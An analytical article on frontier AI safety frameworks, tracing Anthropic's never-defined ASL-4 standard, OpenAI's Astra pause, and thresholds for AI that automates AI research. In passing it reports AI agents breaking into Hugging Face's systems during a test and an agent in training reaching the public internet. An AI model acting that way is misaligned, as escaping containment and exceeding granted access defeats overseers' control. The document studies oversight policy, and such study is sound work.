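# Undefined upper tiers in AI safety frameworks and the commitment to pause development

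## What frontier safety frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which capabilities it would consider dangerous in its own models and what it will do once a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea. Most of the text in these policies concerns testing, security and protection against misuse. The most disputed part is a promise to stop if the protections are missing. Some companies promise to stop training (a pause commitment), while others promise only to hold back the finished model (a non-deployment commitment).

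No pause clause had faced a test before 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its policy. In August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the top tier of its framework. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that tier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. Some training stopped for a while, and parts of the release were delayed. Judging whether OpenAI kept its promise requires some knowledge of how these frameworks are meant to work.

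### A novice and a biological weapon

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out clear steps for a model that can help someone with basic training in biology turn a known pathogen into a weapon.

A safety framework begins with a threat model, which describes how a harm could come about. For biological weapons, the scarce resource is expertise. A skilled biologist could probably build one already, and a model might give others the skill by guiding them through the laboratory protocols. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

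A capability threshold is a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools anyone could use in 2021.

Then the company tests the model. OpenAI's evaluations cover five stages of developing and using a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may get around refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests first, each with a warning score set in advance. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials, can follow.

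The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group makes a determination, the formal finding that a model has, has not or may have crossed a threshold, based on "holistic judgment" rather than on the scores alone. It can also ask for more research. It sends its recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

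If the model is over the High threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, from theft. Before any outside release, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse, such as refusals that hold up under attack or monitoring that catches a dangerous user in time. Staff document these safeguards and the remaining risk. If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI does not release the model. The Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can run the whole process without a human. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

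For all this to bind the company, four things have to be true on the day such a model turns up.

A threshold must be clear enough for a reader to tell whether a model is over it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for the first AI Safety Summit, recommended "specific, testable observations" on which different observers with the same information would agree. "Meaningful" assistance falls short of that, because two honest biologists could read the same transcripts and disagree. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) came closer by setting its self-replication threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. But the UK guide also conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. Companies therefore still need to use judgment, which gives them some room to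 reach the conclusion they prefer.

The company must also have a safeguard standard that states which protections the threshold requires. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they are in place. Anthropic's later policy listed seven criteria for releasing a model that needed ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. One required red-teamers (people who attack the model on the company's behalf) to show that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. An outsider can at least ask to see that evidence. OpenAI's standard for High is looser, consisting of an appendix of examples that the company warns readers not to treat as a definitive checklist.

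At OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold work for the company that a positive finding would constrain. Its earlier framework let the board reverse the leadership's decisions, but gave the advisory group no power to "filibuster". A developer can also act without certainty. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Astra announcement of 7 August, reports only that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and OpenAI tightened its controls on that basis.

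Last, the rule must still be in force, and the novice example shows how a rule can change without anyone repealing it. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) classed as Critical any model that enabled *anyone* to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and barred further development of a Critical model until mitigations had reduced the risk. The 2025 version has no such entry under Critical. A model that could guide a complete amateur to a known pathogen would now count as High, where a lack of misuse safeguards delays release but not training. One argument for the change is that a known agent is less frightening than a new one for which no vaccine exists. Still, anyone relying on the 2023 text would have expected a halt in development that the 2025 version no longer requires for such a model.

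A competitor clause can have a similar effect without changing the written rule. Under OpenAI's version, if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

### Where the promise came from

Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach behind its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. METR's own explanation of the general idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), is dated a week later. METR wanted a developer to state which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, how it would test for them, and whether it was prepared to pause if it could not improve the protections quickly.

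Part of the appeal was that someone who wanted a moratorium and someone who thought it too early to worry could both accept a halt that depended on test results. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, from October 2023, called this "evaluation-gated scaling" and recommended it to advocates of a pause as the concrete proposal they lacked. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also proposed an early version of a competitor clause, under which a developer that had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals could continue scaling if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

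Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the highest AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore described ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". This is a deferred definition, meaning that a tier is given a name and a consequence before its content is specified.

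OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after mitigation. It could release a model only if the score after mitigation was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. The restriction did not cover work that made a model safer, and OpenAI called pausing a "last resort". In OpenAI's example, a better prompting technique leads its staff to forecast Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and training of that model does not continue until mitigations can keep the risk at High. Astra reached the threshold less than three years later, also in cybersecurity.

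The UK and Republic of Korea governments then gathered the promises into one text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, signed on 21 May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring a model's risks under the company's thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy" it at all. The promise therefore covers training as well as release. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly.

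The frameworks that followed differ in what they cover. Of the twelve in METR's survey, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. METR lists Amazon, Naver and xAI as having conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere as having neither, although all four had signed at Seoul. Being listed does not mean much by itself, because the wording varies. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while NVIDIA was listed for a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

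Such wording can change quickly. In an update for the French summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated that only models scoring "high" or below after mitigation could be developed further. By mid-April, it had replaced that scoring system with the one in the novice example.

### Three kinds of stop

Companies and newspapers use the word "pause" for acts that require quite different sacrifices from a developer. A developer that delays a release can still use the model itself, including for research on the next one. A pause in internal use fully or partly withdraws the model from the company's own staff and automated agents. A pause in training means that the company stops making the model, or its successors, more capable.

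METR's original account of the bioweapon case shows why a framework might restrict deployment in some cases and pause development in others. The developer needs to be sure that no user can get the model to help with a weapon, and that nobody can steal the weights. If it cannot ensure that users get no help, METR wrote, it should refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security improves, because a thief with the weights can get round the refusals and monitoring, and each new model is another that could be stolen. The framework of G42, an Emirati developer, makes much the same division, restricting deployment when deployment safeguards are inadequate and pausing development when security is inadequate. OpenAI's High tier for biology is more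 permissive than METR's example. Its misuse safeguards apply only before external release, so the company could use a model capable of helping a novice with a weapon internally before those safeguards are in place.

OpenAI supplied examples of all three in the summer of 2026. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused access to a model in limited internal use after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities with its Astra model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a "pause in its development", which is broader than what OpenAI had announced. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a pause in training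 itself. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI attributed that slowdown partly to the evidence about Astra and partly to AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It is therefore not a clear example of a threshold triggering a stop. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, along with their evaluation and tool use. The reason this time, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was that an agent in training had got onto the public internet. This invalidated an assumption in OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the system was safe enough to run. The framework's pause clause depends on capability,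 but a company can also stop for other reasons.

### The expensive tiers

Delaying a release loses a company sales, and halting training also sets it back against its rivals. OpenAI wrote in August that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A costly trigger is a threshold that would oblige a developer to bear such costs. The costliest triggers are in the frameworks' top tiers, which are described in the least detail. OpenAI illustrated its High safeguards at length, but in 2025 it had yet to specify the Critical safeguards, even though its framework called for halting development without them. Anthropic's first policy similarly defined ASL-3 but left ASL-4 for later. Have developers attached their most expensive promises to their least defined tiers, and does it matter if they have?

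There is an innocent explanation for leaving a standard undefined. METR pointed out in 2023 that some capabilities, such as automating AI research, might require protections that depend on advances in basic science, whose timing can't be predicted. Nobody could have written those protections down in advance. METR thought a policy might commit to an "indefinite pause" in such a case. On that view, an undefined standard is the strictest kind, because no safeguards can meet it and the company has to remain paused.

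On a suspicious reading, the company can put off writing the missing standard until a model is nearly finished. By then it knows which protections it already has and could set the standard to match them. If the threshold is also vague, the company may never have to conclude that a model has crossed it.

Under the strict reading of an empty tier, a developer that reaches it should stop for as long as the science takes. Under the loose reading, the developer should be able to define the tier by about the time the model is ready. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and 25 days later it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. That is very quick for a scientific advance and perhaps reasonable for a security upgrade, but OpenAI had put off specifying which of the two the Critical tier required.

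## Anthropic's ASL-4 standard, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic named ASL-4 in September 2023 but never published its requirements. It later released a model under ASL-3, the level below, and announced a weapons threshold at which it expected ASL-4 to apply. In February 2026 it stopped defining future safety levels by lists of protections and dropped ASL-4. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online.

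### The 2023 promise

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic was inconsistent about whether its promise to define ASL-4 meant describing the models that would need that level or the protections they would need. The broad promise, to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, appears in a passage about putting off future levels "and their safety measures". The detailed commitments are narrower. Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" and to have a definition of ASL-4 capabilities ready by the same point.

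Under the narrower version of the 2023 commitment, Anthropic could delay the protections until testing showed that a model was close to ASL-4. It would then have to stop training until it had defined the level, updated the policy and put the level's containment measures (mainly security against theft) in place.

One reason Anthropic wanted the ASL-4 tests one level early was that a model can gain dangerous abilities in the middle of a training run. Anthropic therefore planned to test at fixed intervals and stop before the model became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that the same result would have taken without improvements in training methods. It aimed to design tests that a model would trip at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. A model that fell just short of tripping them at one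 check would have about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next, and would trip the tests in time. If Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model without having ASL-4 tests ready, the model could go past ASL-4 before anyone tested for it.

Anthropic also published a guess at what ASL-4 would involve, which it called "so speculative" that the final version would probably look quite different. A model might need ASL-4 if AI had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. Stealing such a model should be prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic mentioned the kind of physical security that intelligence agencies use and software protection fit for top-secret material. Automated systems would monitor every use of the model inside and outside the company, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. External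 audits would help verify all this. Anthropic would also need enough progress in safety research to argue that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures.

Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". That is a good reason to write the standard early, because staff cannot spend years preparing for requirements that nobody has set. Yet this sketch, which Anthropic disowned, remains the fullest account of ASL-4 in any version of the policy.

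### A threshold with no standard

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came out thirteen months later. Anthropic now used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards, where it had previously used the term for models as well. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. About ASL-4, Anthropic wrote only that it was "currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" that would call for those safeguards. It expected models that could automate AI research to need security that could keep out state attackers, but it did not describe that security either.

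Version 2.0 also changed what it would mean to "define evaluations". Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and required its staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below a threshold. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions of that kind. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

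Anthropic added the missing threshold on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The existing threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was renamed CBRN-3. It covered a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. The new threshold, CBRN-4, covered a model that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state's weapons development. In an appendix, Anthropic described this more concretely as a model that could help a team with the skills of recent biology PhD graduates approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

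This threshold is fairly specific, though no single test could settle whether a model had reached it. The column beside it, for required safeguards, was nearly empty. Anthropic wrote that it expected the threshold to require ASL-4 security and deployment standards, and that it planned "to add more information about what those entail in a future update." In its entry on automated AI research, it said ASL-4 security was meant to prevent states from stealing the model weights. It gave no criteria for judging whether security was good enough to do that, and it gave neither criteria nor a purpose for ASL-4 deployment.

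Anthropic also changed the deadline. It now committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible, and at minimum before training or deploying" a model that reached it. Read literally, this still barred Anthropic from training a CBRN-4 model while ASL-4 was undefined. But it allowed the company to write the standard at the last moment, which is hard to identify in advance because a developer often learns what a model can do only by training it. There was also a procedure for missing safeguards at ASL-3 but not at ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was to use interim measures of equal strength or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable model until its security was adequate.

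In the changelog on the last page of version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to have the tests for one level ready before it built models at the level below. It said the commitment added "unnecessary complexity" because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its web page of policy updates, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and announced the new promise, but did not mention withdrawing the old one.

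### How much Anthropic wrote about ASL-3

The undefined ASL-4 standard is harder to excuse because Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail before it needed that standard. In 2023 Anthropic asked for "at least many dozens of hours" of attempted misuse by world-class experts in each subject area before an ASL-3 release. It also promised to log all internal use for at least 30 days, and to fix a dangerous vulnerability in, for example, half the time someone would need to cause a catastrophe with it.

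In October 2024, seven months before it applied ASL-3 to anything, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the safeguards it was building. Protection against misuse would have four layers:

- access controls, with vetting for partners who needed looser restrictions
- classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) working in real time
- slower, more thorough monitoring after the fact
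- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's restrictions

For security, it listed seventeen kinds of control, including planting fake model weights to catch intruders and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. By version 2.1, Anthropic had four ASL-3 criteria for security and seven for deployment. It also had a list of the attackers it had to keep out and an estimate that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related work.

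Anthropic had more reason to work on ASL-3 because it was the nearer level, but it still managed to write a usable standard well ahead of time. In 2023 it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant in "the next year or two", and they did so after twenty months. In version 2.0 Anthropic replaced many of the standard's specific controls with broader outcomes, so that it could adapt them as its understanding improved. That is a reason to expect that an early draft of ASL-4 would also need revision, but a weaker reason for having no draft.

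### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. It called the step precautionary. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model was over the CBRN-3 threshold, but it had not confirmed this. Version 2.1 of its policy required it to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The policy also required a second assessment to confirm that ASL-3 was enough. Anthropic tested Opus 4 against the CBRN-4 threshold and concluded that the model had not reached it.

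Eight days before the release, the company had changed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records only one substantive change, which concerns employees who might steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but now it excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, so ASL-3 no longer had to protect the weights from the people who worked with them.

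Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. This is reasonable, although a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument addresses whether the protection was necessary, but not whether Anthropic had it in place when it removed the requirement.

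Anthropic defined ASL-3 in 2023 and still loosened it in the week before it first applied. When a standard is left undefined, readers may suspect that the company will write it late, to fit the protections it already has. Defining the standard early does not prevent a late change, but it lets readers see the change by comparing the two texts.

A second edit to the same footnote does not appear in the changelog. In version 2.1 Anthropic had promised to improve its insider protections "as a part of our ASL-4 preparations", and in version 2.2 it changed this to "ongoing preparations for higher security levels". The change is minor, since the main table still named ASL-4 and promised details in a future update.

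### Whether Anthropic broke the promise

Anthropic had said that it would define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model, and critics saw the release of Opus 4 as a plain breach. Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 while the entry for the ASL-4 requirements was a note that more information would follow.

Anthropic answers by pointing to the changelog, which shows that the commitment was no longer in the policy when Opus 4 came out. This is correct as a matter of compliance. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the document, provided that its board approved and it published each change before acting on it, and it had published this change seven weeks before the release. Anyone who took the 2023 text as an assurance about the future has less reason to be satisfied, because a commitment does little to constrain a company that can cancel it shortly before it falls due. Opus 4 was probably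 already in training when Anthropic removed this one.

Anthropic also arguably did what it had promised, if naming the threshold was enough. The detailed wording of its 2023 text required a public definition of ASL-4 capabilities and a way to test for them, and by May 2025 Anthropic had published CBRN-4 and tested Opus 4 against it. It had not published the "warning sign evaluation protocols" that the 2023 text also mentioned, but since October 2024 it had stopped fixing its tests in advance for any threshold.

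That defence mostly works for the narrow promise but fails for the broad one, because "ASL-4" was by then Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had left those safeguards out. The 2023 rules undercut another possible defence, that Opus 4 was never an ASL-3 model in the 2023 sense because Anthropic had not found it to be over the ASL-3 threshold. Under those rules, the deadline came when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic had deliberately set the tests to trigger early, so waiting for proof that a model was over the threshold would have defeated their purpose.

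The accusation of a breach is therefore too strong, at least against the policy in force. Critics have a better complaint about Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise, which was that thresholds do not fall into neat levels. Anthropic's own table supports that reason, since AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research, called for ASL-3 security despite its number. But this justifies only dropping the numbers. Anthropic had already named the CBRN-4 threshold, and it could have described the protections a CBRN-4 model would need without using numbered levels.

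Dropping the promise also affected models beyond Opus 4. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to setting the tests for each level before training a model at the level below, so ASL-5 tests were due before it trained an ASL-4 model. After March 2025 it was publicly committed to reviewing its thresholds at each upgrade, but it no longer had to set the next level's tests before training reached that point.

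### ASL-4 after the 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead of issuing the "future update" in the form it had announced. The new version also ended the pause commitment. In a short appendix on the safety levels (Appendix B), Anthropic said it would still use the ASL terms for the protections on its existing models. For future levels, it had found that "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid". It preferred to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems, and which attackers the argument should cover.

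This approach has some merit, because a company can implement every control on a list and still be open to an attack that nobody anticipated, whereas an argument about attackers has to cover whatever they might try. The weakness is that someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might differ widely on this and thought that outside bodies should ultimately decide, but until they do, each developer assesses its own case.

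CBRN-4 became a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production" and no longer covered radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic recommended that, across the industry, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level on the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which is designed to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. That is close to what Anthropic had once expected of ASL-4. In its own plan, Anthropic promised protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", applied to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early.

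The plan is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning in the previous version, 2.2. ASL-3 security did not have to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. But a model over CBRN-4 by definition helps a state's weapons programme, so the justification for leaving those attackers out fails at the threshold where ASL-3 is now the minimum.

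Anthropic can reply that "at least as strong" is a minimum that it may well exceed. Its general defence of the rewrite is that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company's restraint achieves little if others release equally dangerous models with weak protection. That would explain why Anthropic declined to promise, on its own, security that could withstand state attackers. But this defence does not make ASL-3 security adequate for the purpose, and Anthropic's recommendation to the industry implies that it is not.

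Four revisions followed by July, and none of them brought ASL-4 back. Version 3.1, in April, mainly changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, more say over outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the weapons threshold, and the new wording remains in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts whose absence currently holds back new weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapons agent from start to finish without recruiting one of the world's perhaps few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs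 from top universities.

The revision makes the threshold clearer, but raises it in one respect and lowers it in another. In February a model had to give "significant" help; now it has to replace the specialist through the whole process, which is more demanding. The new text also includes weapons with effects comparable to past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas the February text was about far more destructive ones. The typical attacker is now a well-funded team, rather than a state programme as in 2025. ASL-3 security is a more plausible defence against such a team than against a state. But Anthropic did not change its recommendation to the industry to match, and as of version 3.4 its own plan was still ASL-3 or better.

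| Version | Weapons threshold above ASL-3's | Security at that threshold | Protection against misuse at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A guess: AI as the main source of risk in an area such as bioweapons | Speculative sketch: theft prohibitively costly for states | Speculative sketch: monitoring of all use, with automatic shutdown |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Still in preparation | None given | None given |
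| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | CBRN-4: substantial help to a state programme | ASL-4 expected: protection from theft by states, no criteria | ASL-4 expected: details in "a future update" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons | At least as strong as ASL-3; about RAND SL4 recommended for the industry | At least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses; stronger resistance to jailbreaks recommended for the industry |
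| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | A substitute for world-leading weapons specialists | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic has done some of the work that ASL-4 would have called for, without calling it ASL-4. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It hoped that this would help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September. This is real progress on one part of the problem, but matching bounty hunters is different from matching a state with a large team devoted to the task, and finding a jailbreak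 is only the first step towards closing it. Anthropic could also revise the roadmap that contained the goal, and it never made meeting the goal a condition for training or releasing a model.

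## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

Weapons thresholds concern what outsiders might do with a model, but developers also set thresholds for their own use of models to build better ones. Anthropic worries that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that every other dangerous capability arrives "very quickly". OpenAI worries that new risks would appear faster than its staff could find them, and that people could lose control of the system doing the research.

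Crossing one of these thresholds can seriously disrupt a company's work. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development at the Critical level, and the promises to delay development that remained after Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite apply only to models over its AI R&D threshold. It is also unusually hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed one. Testers can recruit novices to find out whether a model helps them make a weapon, but finding out whether a model has sped up Anthropic's research requires knowing how fast that research would have gone without it, and there is no control group for that comparison.

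### The definitions

| Policy | Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-4 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-5 | The model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Automated R&D | The model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
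| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated R&D | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help |
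| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist; or it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Machine-learning R&D acceleration | The model has sped up AI development enough that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |
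| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Machine-learning R&D automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

In its 2025 policies, Anthropic measured acceleration by effective compute, which it had once used to schedule its tests. It estimated that the effective compute behind the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). The threshold is demanding, but someone with the training records could calculate whether it had been met.

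The AI R&D-4 threshold, set at the level of an entry-level researcher, was much lower. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only the higher threshold, but said it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder consequences. Version 3.4 still includes that remark, but Anthropic has not added any such threshold in it.

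Readers of version 3.0 then noticed that, in its wording, compressing two years into one could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied that it had meant the rate. That condition is harder to meet, because research also needs computing power and time. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still waits just as long for a training run to finish.

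In version 3.1, Anthropic therefore replaced the sentence with two alternative tests. A model passes the substitution test if it could replace the whole research staff. The acceleration test is based on the pace of progress and whether automation plausibly explains it. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold.

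The July change to the acceleration test excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, and chips then become scarce, so that growth would fall to threefold without AI tools. The tools bring it back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since a ninefold increase is two successive threefold increases, and the model would probably be over the threshold under version 3.1. It is not over the threshold under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic defended the change by saying that the threshold should catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that steady progress gives no particular reason to expect a runaway. That is a fair description of the danger, but a company in this position would already depend on its models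 for half its progress without being over any AI R&D threshold. Anthropic conceded in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The three companies also set different thresholds. If automation tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic would cross its threshold, but OpenAI would not meet its test of a fivefold speed-up, and the result for Google DeepMind would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's High level is hard to apply because it compares researchers with their 2024 selves. Many of the people doing the work in late 2026 will have joined after 2024, so they will have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI.

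### The arithmetic of a lagging indicator

OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist its leading indicator for Critical and the fivefold speed-up its lagging indicator. The first should appear before the acceleration does, but the second is the acceleration itself, so by the time anyone has confirmed it, some of the progress the threshold was meant to guard against has already happened.

If progress runs at *s* times its normal pace and the speed-up takes *t* months to confirm, *s* × *t* months' worth of normal progress occurs before the threshold is met. OpenAI requires the speed-up to last "several months". If that means three, a fivefold speed-up produces 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company has to halt. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace, so about three new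 generations would exist by then. If "several months" means six, the figures are 30 months and about six generations.

If a company takes three months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, only six months' worth of normal progress will have occurred in that time. But a doubling is harder to recognise than a fivefold jump, because a new data centre or one good idea might produce it temporarily. If a careful company waited a year to be sure, two years' worth of normal progress would have occurred.

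Even these figures are too low, because the pace of progress is unlikely to jump from normal to five times normal overnight. If it rose steadily over a year, that year would contain three years of normal progress, all before the three-month period began.

Both companies can act earlier. Anthropic's acceleration test covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. OpenAI's leading indicator needs no waiting period, although OpenAI has not said how it would recognise a superhuman research scientist that had not yet sped anything up. OpenAI also intended High to serve as a warning, which works only if the company notices when it reaches High. It wrote that by the time it reached High, it would need to have made "significant progress" on the safety research and security that Critical would demand.

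### What became of the autonomy thresholds

Before developers wrote thresholds for automated research, they worried mainly about models that could survive on their own. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and gather resources. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not by itself require them. Anthropic said it had included self-replication partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out the real threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had described, called for ASL-3.

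By March 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic used it as an early sign of self-replication and similar abilities. It also used it as an easy way to rule out that a model could automate research, since a model that could not manage a day's programming could not replace a researcher.

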